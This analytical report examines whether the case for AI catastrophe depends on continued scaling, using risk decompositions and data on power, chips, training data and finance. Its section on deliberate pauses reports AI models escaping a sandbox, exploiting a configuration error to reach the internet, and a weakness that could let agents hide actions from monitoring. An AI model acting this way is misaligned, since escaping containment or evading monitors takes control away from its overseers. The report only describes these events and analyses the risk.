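# Whether the case for AI catastrophe depends on continued scaling of current methods

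## The risk argument and where scaling enters it

Most recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has come from one approach. Developers train a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, to predict text and other data that people have made. They then train it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. The main products are language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and agents, which are language models that use software tools to do tasks with many steps. This report uses "current methods" to mean this training and the systems it produces. Successive models have used more computing power, data and money, and scaling means improving AI by increasing those inputs.

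Over the same years, researchers, philosophers and some heads of AI companies have warned that AI could end in catastrophe, by which they mostly mean human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The warnings have grown alongside the spending, and the two can easily be read as a single prediction that models will grow until they become dangerous. On that reading, a scaling stall, meaning a lasting halt or sharp slowdown in the growth of the inputs or in the capability developers get from them, would remove the danger. Capabilities were still rising quickly in late 2026, so a stall is hypothetical. Supposing one is still useful, because any premise that would survive a stall does not depend on scaling.

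### The argument in three steps

The general argument is that people will build AI far more capable than themselves, that it will be hard to give that AI safe aims, and that if its aims are unsafe, people will lose control of it and possibly their lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known long version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Joseph Carlsmith later divided a similar argument into six premises and assigned a probability to each.

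Agar's *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016) sets out Bostrom's reasoning in order to dispute it. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general fields. He then relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be kind. Writing down a good goal may not help much, because the machine could satisfy the words in a way that nobody wanted. If told to make people smile, for example, it might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent smiles. Finally, Bostrom argues that extra resources and fewer opponents would usually help a machine achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is, and that human beings are both a possible threat and a physical resource.

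Agar's own objection concerns the second step. He grants that nobody has solved the control problem, Bostrom's name for the difficulty of controlling what a superintelligence would do, but he denies that this is a reason for delay. He distinguishes unsolved problems that engineers know how to work on, such as the limited range of electric cars in 2016, from those that nobody knows how to approach, such as fetching a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous. He puts control in the first group because he expects machines to acquire agency (the ability to form plans about the world and act on them) gradually, which he thinks will give people ample protection along the way. Gradual agency is plausible enough, but the argument also assumes that developers will use the time well, and Agar himself leaves some probability of disaster. His reasoning also weakens the hope that a stall would bring safety.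 If solutions come out of AI progress, a stall would delay them too, so a ten-year stall would provide less than ten years' worth of preparation.

### An argument older than language models

None of these steps is about language models, because the argument predates them. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

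The mechanism most often cited for the first step came from the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." He offered little else on the second and third steps. He wanted the machine built early, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on this.

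Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, which is a fair sketch of what developers later built. But he allowed that it might not use a neural network at all, and the intelligence explosion does not depend on one. He thought cost would limit how soon the machine could be built. Simulating every neuron of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and he doubted that anyone would spend more than a small fraction of that before seeing a working machine. He still thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. He was wrong, which counts against his judgment of dates. Every further decade without an intelligence explosion is also some evidence against the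 mechanism, though weak evidence as long as no machine has met his definition of ultraintelligence.

Bostrom was more careful about dates and less committed to a method. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, written for general readers after the book appeared, he said that he had no strong opinion on how long it would take. He described several technical paths. Programmers might borrow principles from the brain, work out intelligence mathematically from first principles, rely on brute computing power, or scan a particular human brain and run a copy of it. Improving human intelligence first would be an indirect path, since cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. He wrote that nobody knew which path would get there first. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a premise-by-premise map of the book, supports the first step of the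 argument with two claims, neither of which is a forecast about any one kind of program. The first is that alternative technological paths exist, and the second is that intelligent systems help to improve intelligent systems.

Scaling enters the argument mainly as evidence about when and how the first step will come true. Bostrom's article hints at this when it says that massive hardware could to some extent substitute for deep mathematical insight. His earlier essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, reports that several authors gave superintelligence a substantial chance within a few decades, perhaps because of growing hardware performance. Language models turned that loose expectation into a trend that people could measure and extrapolate. The trend also has some bearing on the second step, because how hard it is to give an AI safe aims may depend on how people build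 it. It has little bearing on the claim that a vastly more capable agent with unsafe aims would be hard to stop.

Present-day advocates describe their position in the same way. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are unsure whether large language models (LLMs) could get that far. They discuss LLMs because that approach is the one now working, and they say their warning concerns superintelligence, however developers reach it. This clarifies what they meant to argue, but not how much of the urgency in their case, and in others like it, would remain if scaling stalled.

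### What "continued scaling" can mean

People who disagree about whether scaling will continue often mean different things by it. It can mean that companies keep increasing the computing power and money they put into training and running AI. It can mean that language models keep gaining the abilities that matter for the argument. Or it can mean, more broadly, that developers keep relying on deep learning, the family of techniques that trains many-layered neural networks, whatever those networks are used for.

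Any of these can fail while the others hold. Spending could level off while language models go on improving, because researchers find ways to get the same capability from less computing power. Spending could also keep rising while language models stop gaining the relevant abilities, even if they improve at other things. Developers might respond with a different kind of neural network, and deep learning would then continue to advance even though language models had stalled. Only a replacement for deep learning itself would end continuity in the broadest sense, and that replacement could be more capable than anything before it.

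Even "language models will not scale" is ambiguous. Byrnes (2023), *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, is an essay by a researcher who expects language models to fall short but still fears catastrophe. A reader commenting on it distinguished several versions of the claim. One is that the present design will never match general human intelligence, however large it is made. Another is that the transformer (the network architecture behind nearly all language models) will fail if it learns only to predict language, though it might succeed with other data or objectives. A third is that the transformer itself is the obstacle, and a language model with another architecture or training process might succeed. These versions differ considerably in what would have to change to get past the obstacle and in how long a delay to expect.

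The main evidence for extrapolating from inputs to results is a set of regularities called scaling laws. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers have found that loss falls smoothly as computing power, data and model size increase together, roughly according to the power law L = L₀ + a·C^(−b), where C is computing power, L₀ is a floor that no amount of computing power removes, and a and b are constants fitted to experimental results. Each equal proportional cut in the loss above the floor requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. If b were 0.05, for example, ten times the computing power would cut this part of the loss by about 11%, and halving it would take roughly a million times as much. Steady progress along such a curve therefore requires inputs that grow exponentially, which is why a halt in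 their growth would matter so much. Because the curve describes only prediction error, researchers cannot tell from it at what loss a model will be able to run a research project or deceive an auditor.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, uses scaling laws against the whole argument. He agrees that the prominent warnings of 2025 rest on the reasoning of Good and Bostrom, but objects that this reasoning has no empirical support. Citing Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), he notes that the power laws hold across more than six orders of magnitude, without the sudden acceleration that self-improving machines should produce. The gains came from ever larger inputs. He adds that yearly research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, fell from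 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The test result is weak evidence, since gains on any test must shrink as scores approach the maximum. The smooth curve is better evidence, at least against the idea that self-improvement had already taken over by November 2025, when he wrote. But it does not refute the first step of the argument. If the feedback Good described is absent and progress comes only from inputs that people control, then the arrival of much stronger AI depends more on continued scaling or on new ideas from human researchers, and a stall would delay it further.

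### Three claims and a way to test them

Three claims about a stall recur in the debate:

- A stall only delays the danger.
- A stall greatly lowers near-term risk, meaning the probability of catastrophe within about ten years.
- The risk does not depend on the paradigm, that is, on the basic way of building AI, with its own training method and architecture.

The first two sound like opposites, and people often argue as though they were. Whether they conflict depends on the date by which one counts the risk, and a simple decomposition makes this plain. For any date T:

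**Total risk by T = risk from systems at today's level + the sum, over all routes to much stronger AI, of (probability that the route arrives first by T) × (probability of catastrophe, given that route and its arrival date)**

A route here is a way of getting to AI much stronger than today's, such as larger language models, a new kind of neural network or a copied brain. Only one route can arrive first, so the probabilities of each route arriving first can be added without double counting. The term for today's systems covers only catastrophes that happen before stronger AI arrives, which also avoids double counting. The formula assigns later harm to the date stronger AI arrives, although the harm might come some years afterwards.

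Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, likewise organised their analysis by pathway. This choice can change the probability estimate. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reaches its low figure by multiplying the probabilities of a chain of conditions, all of which must hold for artificial general intelligence to transform the world by that date, and it warns that this method can miss parallel paths to the same outcome. If three independent routes each had a 30% chance of success by some date, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 66%. A forecaster who found one route blocked and looked no further would miss most of that chance.

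A toy example with invented figures shows how a stall affects the total risk. Suppose that, without a stall, much stronger AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and that a stall cuts these chances to 15% and 80%. Suppose also that its arrival brings a 20% chance of catastrophe (extinction or permanent loss of human control), regardless of how or when it arrives. The example leaves out today's systems for now.

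| | Without a stall | With a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI arrives by 2035 | 50% | 15% |
| Catastrophe by 2035 | 10% | 3% |
| Stronger AI arrives by 2100 | 90% | 80% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 18% | 16% |

With the stall, the risk of catastrophe by 2035 falls by more than two thirds, but the risk by 2100 falls by only a ninth. Of the seven percentage points of risk removed from the years before 2035, five reappear later in the century. Whether the stall is a great relief or a postponement therefore depends on whether one is planning for the next decade or cares about the whole century.

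This result depends on holding the 20% fixed and leaving out existing systems, and both assumptions are disputable. If today's systems added one percentage point of risk by 2035 with or without a stall, the stall would still lower near-term risk from 11% to 4%, but a quarter of the remaining risk would come from existing technology. The danger may also depend on when AI arrives. If better preparation halved the danger for any AI that arrives after 2035, risk by 2100 would be 14% without a stall and 9.5% with one, a reduction of about a third.

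The stall could raise the risk if other routes are more dangerous than language models. Suppose the 90% chance of arrival by 2100 is made up of 60% for language models and 30% for other routes, and the stall changes these to 10% and 70% because other routes have time to get there first. If arrival carried a 30% chance of catastrophe by other routes and 20% by language models, the stall would raise the risk by 2100 from 21% to 23%. If the chance for other routes were 10% instead, the stall would lower the risk from 15% to 9%.

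## What could stop scaling, and what each cause would leave running

How much a stall would change those probabilities depends on its cause. A shortage of electricity would limit how many chips can run, whereas a war over Taiwan would cut off new chips but leave the old ones working. Under almost any cause, existing chips would still run, people could keep using the models already trained, new people and organisations could start using AI, and researchers could keep looking for better algorithms.

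### The physical limits as they looked in 2024

Estimates of physical limits usually start from *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI. It measures a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps that chips perform. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute, the number of these operations in a run, was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run of 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. The increase in compute from GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote only rudimentary text, to GPT-4 was about as large.

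The study concluded that such a run would probably be feasible. For each constraint, it estimated how much a single developer could obtain by 2030 and how large a run that would allow. An H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip. A token is a word, part of a word, or a comparable piece of an image or recording.

| Constraint | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run allowed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
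| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | (a limit on speed) | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The low ends of the ranges for power, chips and data fall below 2 × 10²⁹, so the conclusion was not certain. Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips next. It left open whether companies would choose to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

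It is too early to know whether the forecast will hold. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so reaching 2 × 10²⁹ would require a further 400-fold increase. At the fivefold annual growth seen since 2020, that would take a little under four years. Epoch AI's later study, *AI in 2030*, also found that the trends could continue to the end of the decade. The most credible reasons it gave for a slowdown included changes in investor sentiment and tight regulation, as well as shortages of chips or energy.

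### Electric power

The 2024 study estimated the power needed for a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run in 2030 by scaling up from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 chips drawing about 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But chips would be about four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic would double that saving, and training for three times as long would cut the power needed to a third. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 GW.

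American power stations produced an average of 477 GW in 2023, which is enough for a training run of several gigawatts, but getting that much power to one place is harder. The most recent US power stations above 3 GW took around five years to build, and existing plants have probably sold much of their output in advance. Developers can spread a run over several sites or pay for new gas or solar power, which Epoch AI thought could arrive three to five years after a decision to build. Epoch AI estimated that the power infrastructure would cost about 40% as much as the chips, so power seems more likely to delay scaling than to stop it.

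Newer figures are consistent with this. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will each draw 4 to 16 GW, according to Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that AI as a whole was drawing tens of gigawatts by July 2026, about as much as New York State. Capacity was still growing in June, when Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024.

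If power ran short late in the decade, growth might slow for three to five years. Data centres that already had a supply would keep running. Chips have been getting about 28% more efficient each year, so a fixed power supply would support more computing over time. Near-term risk would fall a little, but risk over the century would hardly change.

### Chips, memory and Taiwan

In 2024 the parts of an AI chip that most limited production were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, and that demand still outstripped supply in November 2026. Memory remains part of the shortage. Microsoft told analysts in October that higher memory and storage costs would help push up its spending in the first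 half of 2027, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *微軟資本支出低於預期*. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had said in February that he saw no relief until 2028.

Leading laboratories can outgrow the chip industry for a while by taking a larger share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. From then on, fourfold growth would require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. Otherwise, it expects a slowdown rather than a sudden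 stop. Even if spending stayed constant, companies would add chips for years, the chips would improve, and companies could train new models on the computing power they had.

Ordinary users feel a compute shortage sooner. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand for their output roughly tenfold, though it called both sets of figures highly uncertain. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers were already running into usage limits and outages in April. Shortages raise prices and push everyday users towards smaller models, which slows the spread of the most capable systems. The delay is temporary, because small models soon match the abilities of earlier, larger ones.

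A conflict over Taiwan would be much more abrupt. TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, whoever designs them, in its factories on the island. A war or blockade could begin at any time and stop deliveries almost at once, and replacing the lost production would take years even with the plants TSMC has opened elsewhere. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. Without new deliveries, that growth would nearly cease.

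The existing stock of chips would survive a cut-off. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. A tenth of those, running for three months at 40% of their rated speed (10¹⁵ operations a second each), could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twelve times as many as were used to train Grok 4. At least one more large increase in scale would therefore still be possible, and a government at war might requisition the chips for it. The near-term risk of losing control to much stronger AI would probably fall. But a war between nuclear-armed states could itself cause mass death, and a military rush to deploy AI could make today's systems more dangerous.

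### Human-made data and communication delays

Developers can reuse text, but the supply grows slowly. The 2024 study estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words and would grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the total. Efficient training enlarges the model and the dataset together, so the need for data rises roughly with the square root of compute. A run with 100 times the compute needs about ten times the data. This is why a fiftyfold range in the supply of data becomes a range of more than 3,000-fold in the size of the run. The raw count overstates the useful supply, because much of the web is repetitive or poorly written.

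*Slowdown After 2028* is more pessimistic. It expects natural text to run out between about 2027 and 2029, just as the growth of training compute becomes three to four times slower. Repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's launch would then take another 20 to 25 years. This outcome depends on models not having reached the crucial abilities by then, and on reinforcement learning mostly drawing out abilities that a model already has rather than creating general new ones.

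If reinforcement learning can create such abilities, a shortage of text matters much less, because a program can check a model's answer to a mathematics or coding problem without any human example. Developers can also train on text written by other models. Running out of human-made data would make language models less likely to be the first route to much stronger AI, but it would not hinder anything else, including the use of existing models and any method that learns from far less data, as people do.

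Communication delays set a more distant limit. In each training step, the chips process a batch of data and then adjust the network. Signals have to pass through the network's layers in order, and between thousands of chips, before the next step can begin. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but they help less and less beyond a critical size, so a large enough model would need more steps than fit into a run of a few months. Epoch AI put this limit at least fifteen times above its projection for 2030, so it is unlikely to constrain training before the 2030s, and faster connections or different layouts would raise it. Reinforcement learning on long tasks has a related delay, since a model practising a week-long project takes a week to produce a final result, however many chips its trainers own. These delays would not affect smaller runs or existing uses, and would barely change near-term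 risk.

### Falling returns to training and use

Companies could also keep increasing the inputs but gain less from them. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues in *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* that this is happening with reinforcement learning. His evidence is benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers can improve such models by using more compute for reinforcement learning or for producing each answer (inference compute).

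In OpenAI's charts, scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, they rose only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase added about 30 points for inference and about 16 for reinforcement learning. Gaining 60 points from reinforcement learning would take between three and four tenfold increases. Ord treats the slope for reinforcement learning as half that for inference, and so estimates that the same gain would take 10,000 times as much compute.

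Such increases were affordable at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, the text-prediction stage that comes first, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by about 9%. Once the two stages cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost every time someone uses the model.

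Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning productive. But it doubts his figure of 10,000, because he read his slopes from a few points on charts where OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, and because better algorithms can change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of an older one.

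The reply also argues that the recurring cost does not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of roughly five to ten each year. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, scoring about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. After adjusting for the price per token, the cost fell by about two-thirds. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, since small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on tests and tend to be brittle elsewhere.

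The reply weakens Ord's figure more than his general point. New abilities at the frontier could become very expensive while last year's abilities become cheap. If costs fell tenfold each year, a task that cost $50,000 when a model could first do it would cost $500 two years later. Hardware is helping too. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Scaling up pre-training may also bring further gains, because Grok 4's entire training used only about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4's.

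Diminishing returns from scaling could last until researchers found a better method, and nobody can predict when that will happen. They would lower near-term risk by delaying stronger systems, and any that did appear would at first be too expensive to run in large numbers. Existing capabilities would still reach more users each year, including malicious ones.

### A financial crash

Investors are paying for the progress they expect, so they could stop spending if they were disappointed, even while models were still improving. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, told The Guardian that AI research might "hit a wall" and that this could cause a financial crash, because the people investing trillions expect advances to continue at about the current pace. In *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, Landymore reports this warning along with Bengio's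 view that a stall is the less likely outcome.

Investment in AI could crash even if scaling kept improving the models. Suppose lenders finance a data centre expecting an AI company's revenue to triple each year, but it only doubles. The company has grown and its models have improved, but it may be unable to pay the rent it promised. Lenders then charge the whole industry higher interest, planned data centres become unprofitable, and orders for chips fall.

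Spending has grown enough to make this plausible. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* cites an estimate that infrastructure spending by these four and Oracle was growing about 70% a year and their operating cash flow about 23%, so that spending would overtake cash flow around that same quarter. The four companies' combined spending did exceed their operating cash flow that quarter. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent about $45 billion more than their operations brought in, while Microsoft had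 a surplus of under $19 billion. It adds that the four lost nearly $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. Even so, Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend over $300 billion in 2027.

Borrowing fills the gap, but it also exposes the companies to one another's losses. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines $34.5 billion of debt that pays for chips leased to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover up to $29 billion of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. In a crash, Broadcom could have to cover those losses just as its own sales were falling. Most of the debt with this protection pays 5.75% interest, while lenders without it, who are also last in line for repayment, receive 8.5%. Nvidia's chief executive estimates, according to The Information, that one gigawatt of data-centre capacity can cost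 $50 billion. On that sum, the higher rate would add nearly $1.4 billion a year in interest.

Sources disagree about whether money is already the limit. The Information calls capital the primary bottleneck. Epoch AI thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate constraint, because investors lent nearly $50 billion for a programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. That lending is good evidence that money is available while investors are confident, but it is little evidence of what lenders would do after a default. By late October 2026, rising interest rates had made investors worry that some might withdraw.

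If funding collapsed, spending would probably run down over a year or more, because companies would still have obligations to meet. Alphabet alone had over $1 trillion in purchase commitments, leases and similar obligations, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). The chips would also remain, since lenders could seize and resell them, perhaps at low prices. A laboratory short of cash could move chips from research to serving paying customers. Epoch AI estimated that AI's power use was split about equally between training, experiments and serving users, so there would be many chips to move. Development would shrink much more than use, and safety research might also lose funding. Earlier funding collapses in AI lasted years, and another of that length would lower near-term risk considerably. It would lower long-term risk much less, because later investors could resume with better algorithms.

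### Deliberate limits

Laboratories and governments can also choose to stop training while chips and money remain plentiful. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment), as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September after another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had suspended some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

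That pause lasted 11 days and covered both reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Three weeks later two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes.

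The eleven-day pause was too short to affect when stronger AI arrives, and it did not apply to OpenAI's competitors. Its value depended on the repairs, which reduced a risk from systems that already existed.

A government limit could last much longer and cover every company in its jurisdiction. It could also restrict the use of existing models, which a data shortage would not affect. But a cap on the size of training runs weakens as algorithms improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, then after five years a training run within the cap could achieve what would have required 32 times as much compute at the start. Meanwhile, chip production might create a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that developers could use as soon as they had a new algorithm or the limit ended. A cap would lower near-term risk for as long as states enforced it,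 but it would lower long-term risk only if people used the time to make AI safer.

### The causes compared

The durations and effects in the table below are rough judgments. "Risk" means the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control, except where the table mentions war.

| Cause | Likely duration | What stops | What continues | Near-term risk | Long-term risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
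| Electric power | 3–5 years, from the late 2020s | Fast growth of the largest sites | Existing sites, research, spread to users | Slightly lower | Little change |
| Chips and memory | A few years at a time | Fast growth in training and use | Existing chips, research, spread of smaller models | Slightly lower | Little change |
| Conflict over Taiwan | Several years, from any date | Most new advanced chips | Existing chips, research, military use | Lower from stronger AI, but war adds a risk of mass death | Uncertain |
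| Human-made data | Lasting, from about 2027 or later | Gains from adding more text | Reinforcement learning, other data, all current uses | Lower if reinforcement learning cannot fill the gap | Depends on other routes |
| Communication delays | Until hardware or methods change, probably from the 2030s | Single runs above the ceiling | Smaller runs and all current uses | Almost no change | Little change |
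| Falling returns | Until researchers find better methods | Affordable gains at the frontier | Cheaper versions of existing abilities, wider spread | Lower | Depends on new methods |
| Financial crash | Several years | Most new data centres, much research | Paid services, cheap second-hand chips, some research | Considerably lower | Slightly lower |
| Pause by one laboratory | Days to weeks | Its own frontier training | Competitors' training, chip production, most use | Slightly lower if the repairs work | Little change |
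| Government limit | As long as states enforce it | Large training runs, perhaps some uses | Algorithmic research, chip production | Considerably lower while it holds | Lower if the time produces better safety |

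## How far a compute slowdown delays AI capabilities

Most of the causes above would slow the growth of computing power without ending it. Estimating the resulting delay in AI capabilities requires a measure of capability and a rule that connects it to compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives such a rule for a measure called the time horizon. An AI model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

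The evaluator METR introduced the time-horizon measure, mainly for software tasks, and found that the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) cautions that the horizon does not show how long an AI can work on its own, and that many people overstate the measure's precision.

### Why the two growth rates are proportional

The model has two equations. The first is:

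**Y = F(A × C)**

Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods multiply the value of that compute. Doubling A lets a developer do with one chip what used to take two. The product A × C is effective compute, and F is whatever function turns it into a time horizon.

The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

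E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas before training the final model. The constant λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find as A rises. Economists use the same form for research in general, usually with researchers as the input.

The result follows in three steps, using growth rates (proportional changes per year):

1. Let γ be the percentage rise in the time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. Since effective compute is A times C, its growth rate is the sum of theirs, so growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).
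2. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up until A^β catches up, and in the opposite case it slows down. It therefore settles where the two grow equally fast, which means that growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.
3. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate g, substituting the second result into the first gives growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

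If γ, λ and β are constants, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Compute affects the time horizon through both the size of training runs and the experiments that improve algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues infer from the steady growth of compute and time horizons between 2019 and 2025 that γ has been constant.

### Testing the rule

To check this, they looked at two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer used nearly the same methods to build models of several sizes, so C varies within a family while A stays fixed. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families.

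The test had 30 data points. The team inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks, but measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (an R² of 0.906) after the team gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the biggest model with too little data for its size. Correcting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

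That is a good fit over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but two families are a small sample. The test also covers only the first equation, so it provides no evidence that algorithms improve in proportion to experimental compute. The historical record cannot show whether they do, because two quantities that both grow steadily over the same years will look proportional whether or not one causes the other.

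The second equation also leaves out researchers, which by assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without more chips. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, gave them two thirds of the weight in research, and assumed OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute still matters directly and staff numbers grow slowly. If a shortage of money also slowed hiring, the cut would be closer to 50%.

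It is unclear whether researchers could make up for missing experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill co-wrote, describes the existing attempt to measure this as inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers find experiments very valuable, though they might still make progress with fewer.

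### How long the delay would be

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecasts on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that it would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030. AI would then be able to complete tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

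A compute slowdown causes a longer delay when the required reliability is higher. A model's time horizon is shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%, so the 80% horizon needs more doublings to reach a month. Suppose the horizon doubles four more times, once every seven months, before compute growth halves and each doubling starts to take 14 months. A milestone five doublings away then includes one slow doubling and arrives seven months late, while a milestone eight doublings away includes four and arrives 28 months late. Longer tasks are also delayed more because they require more doublings.

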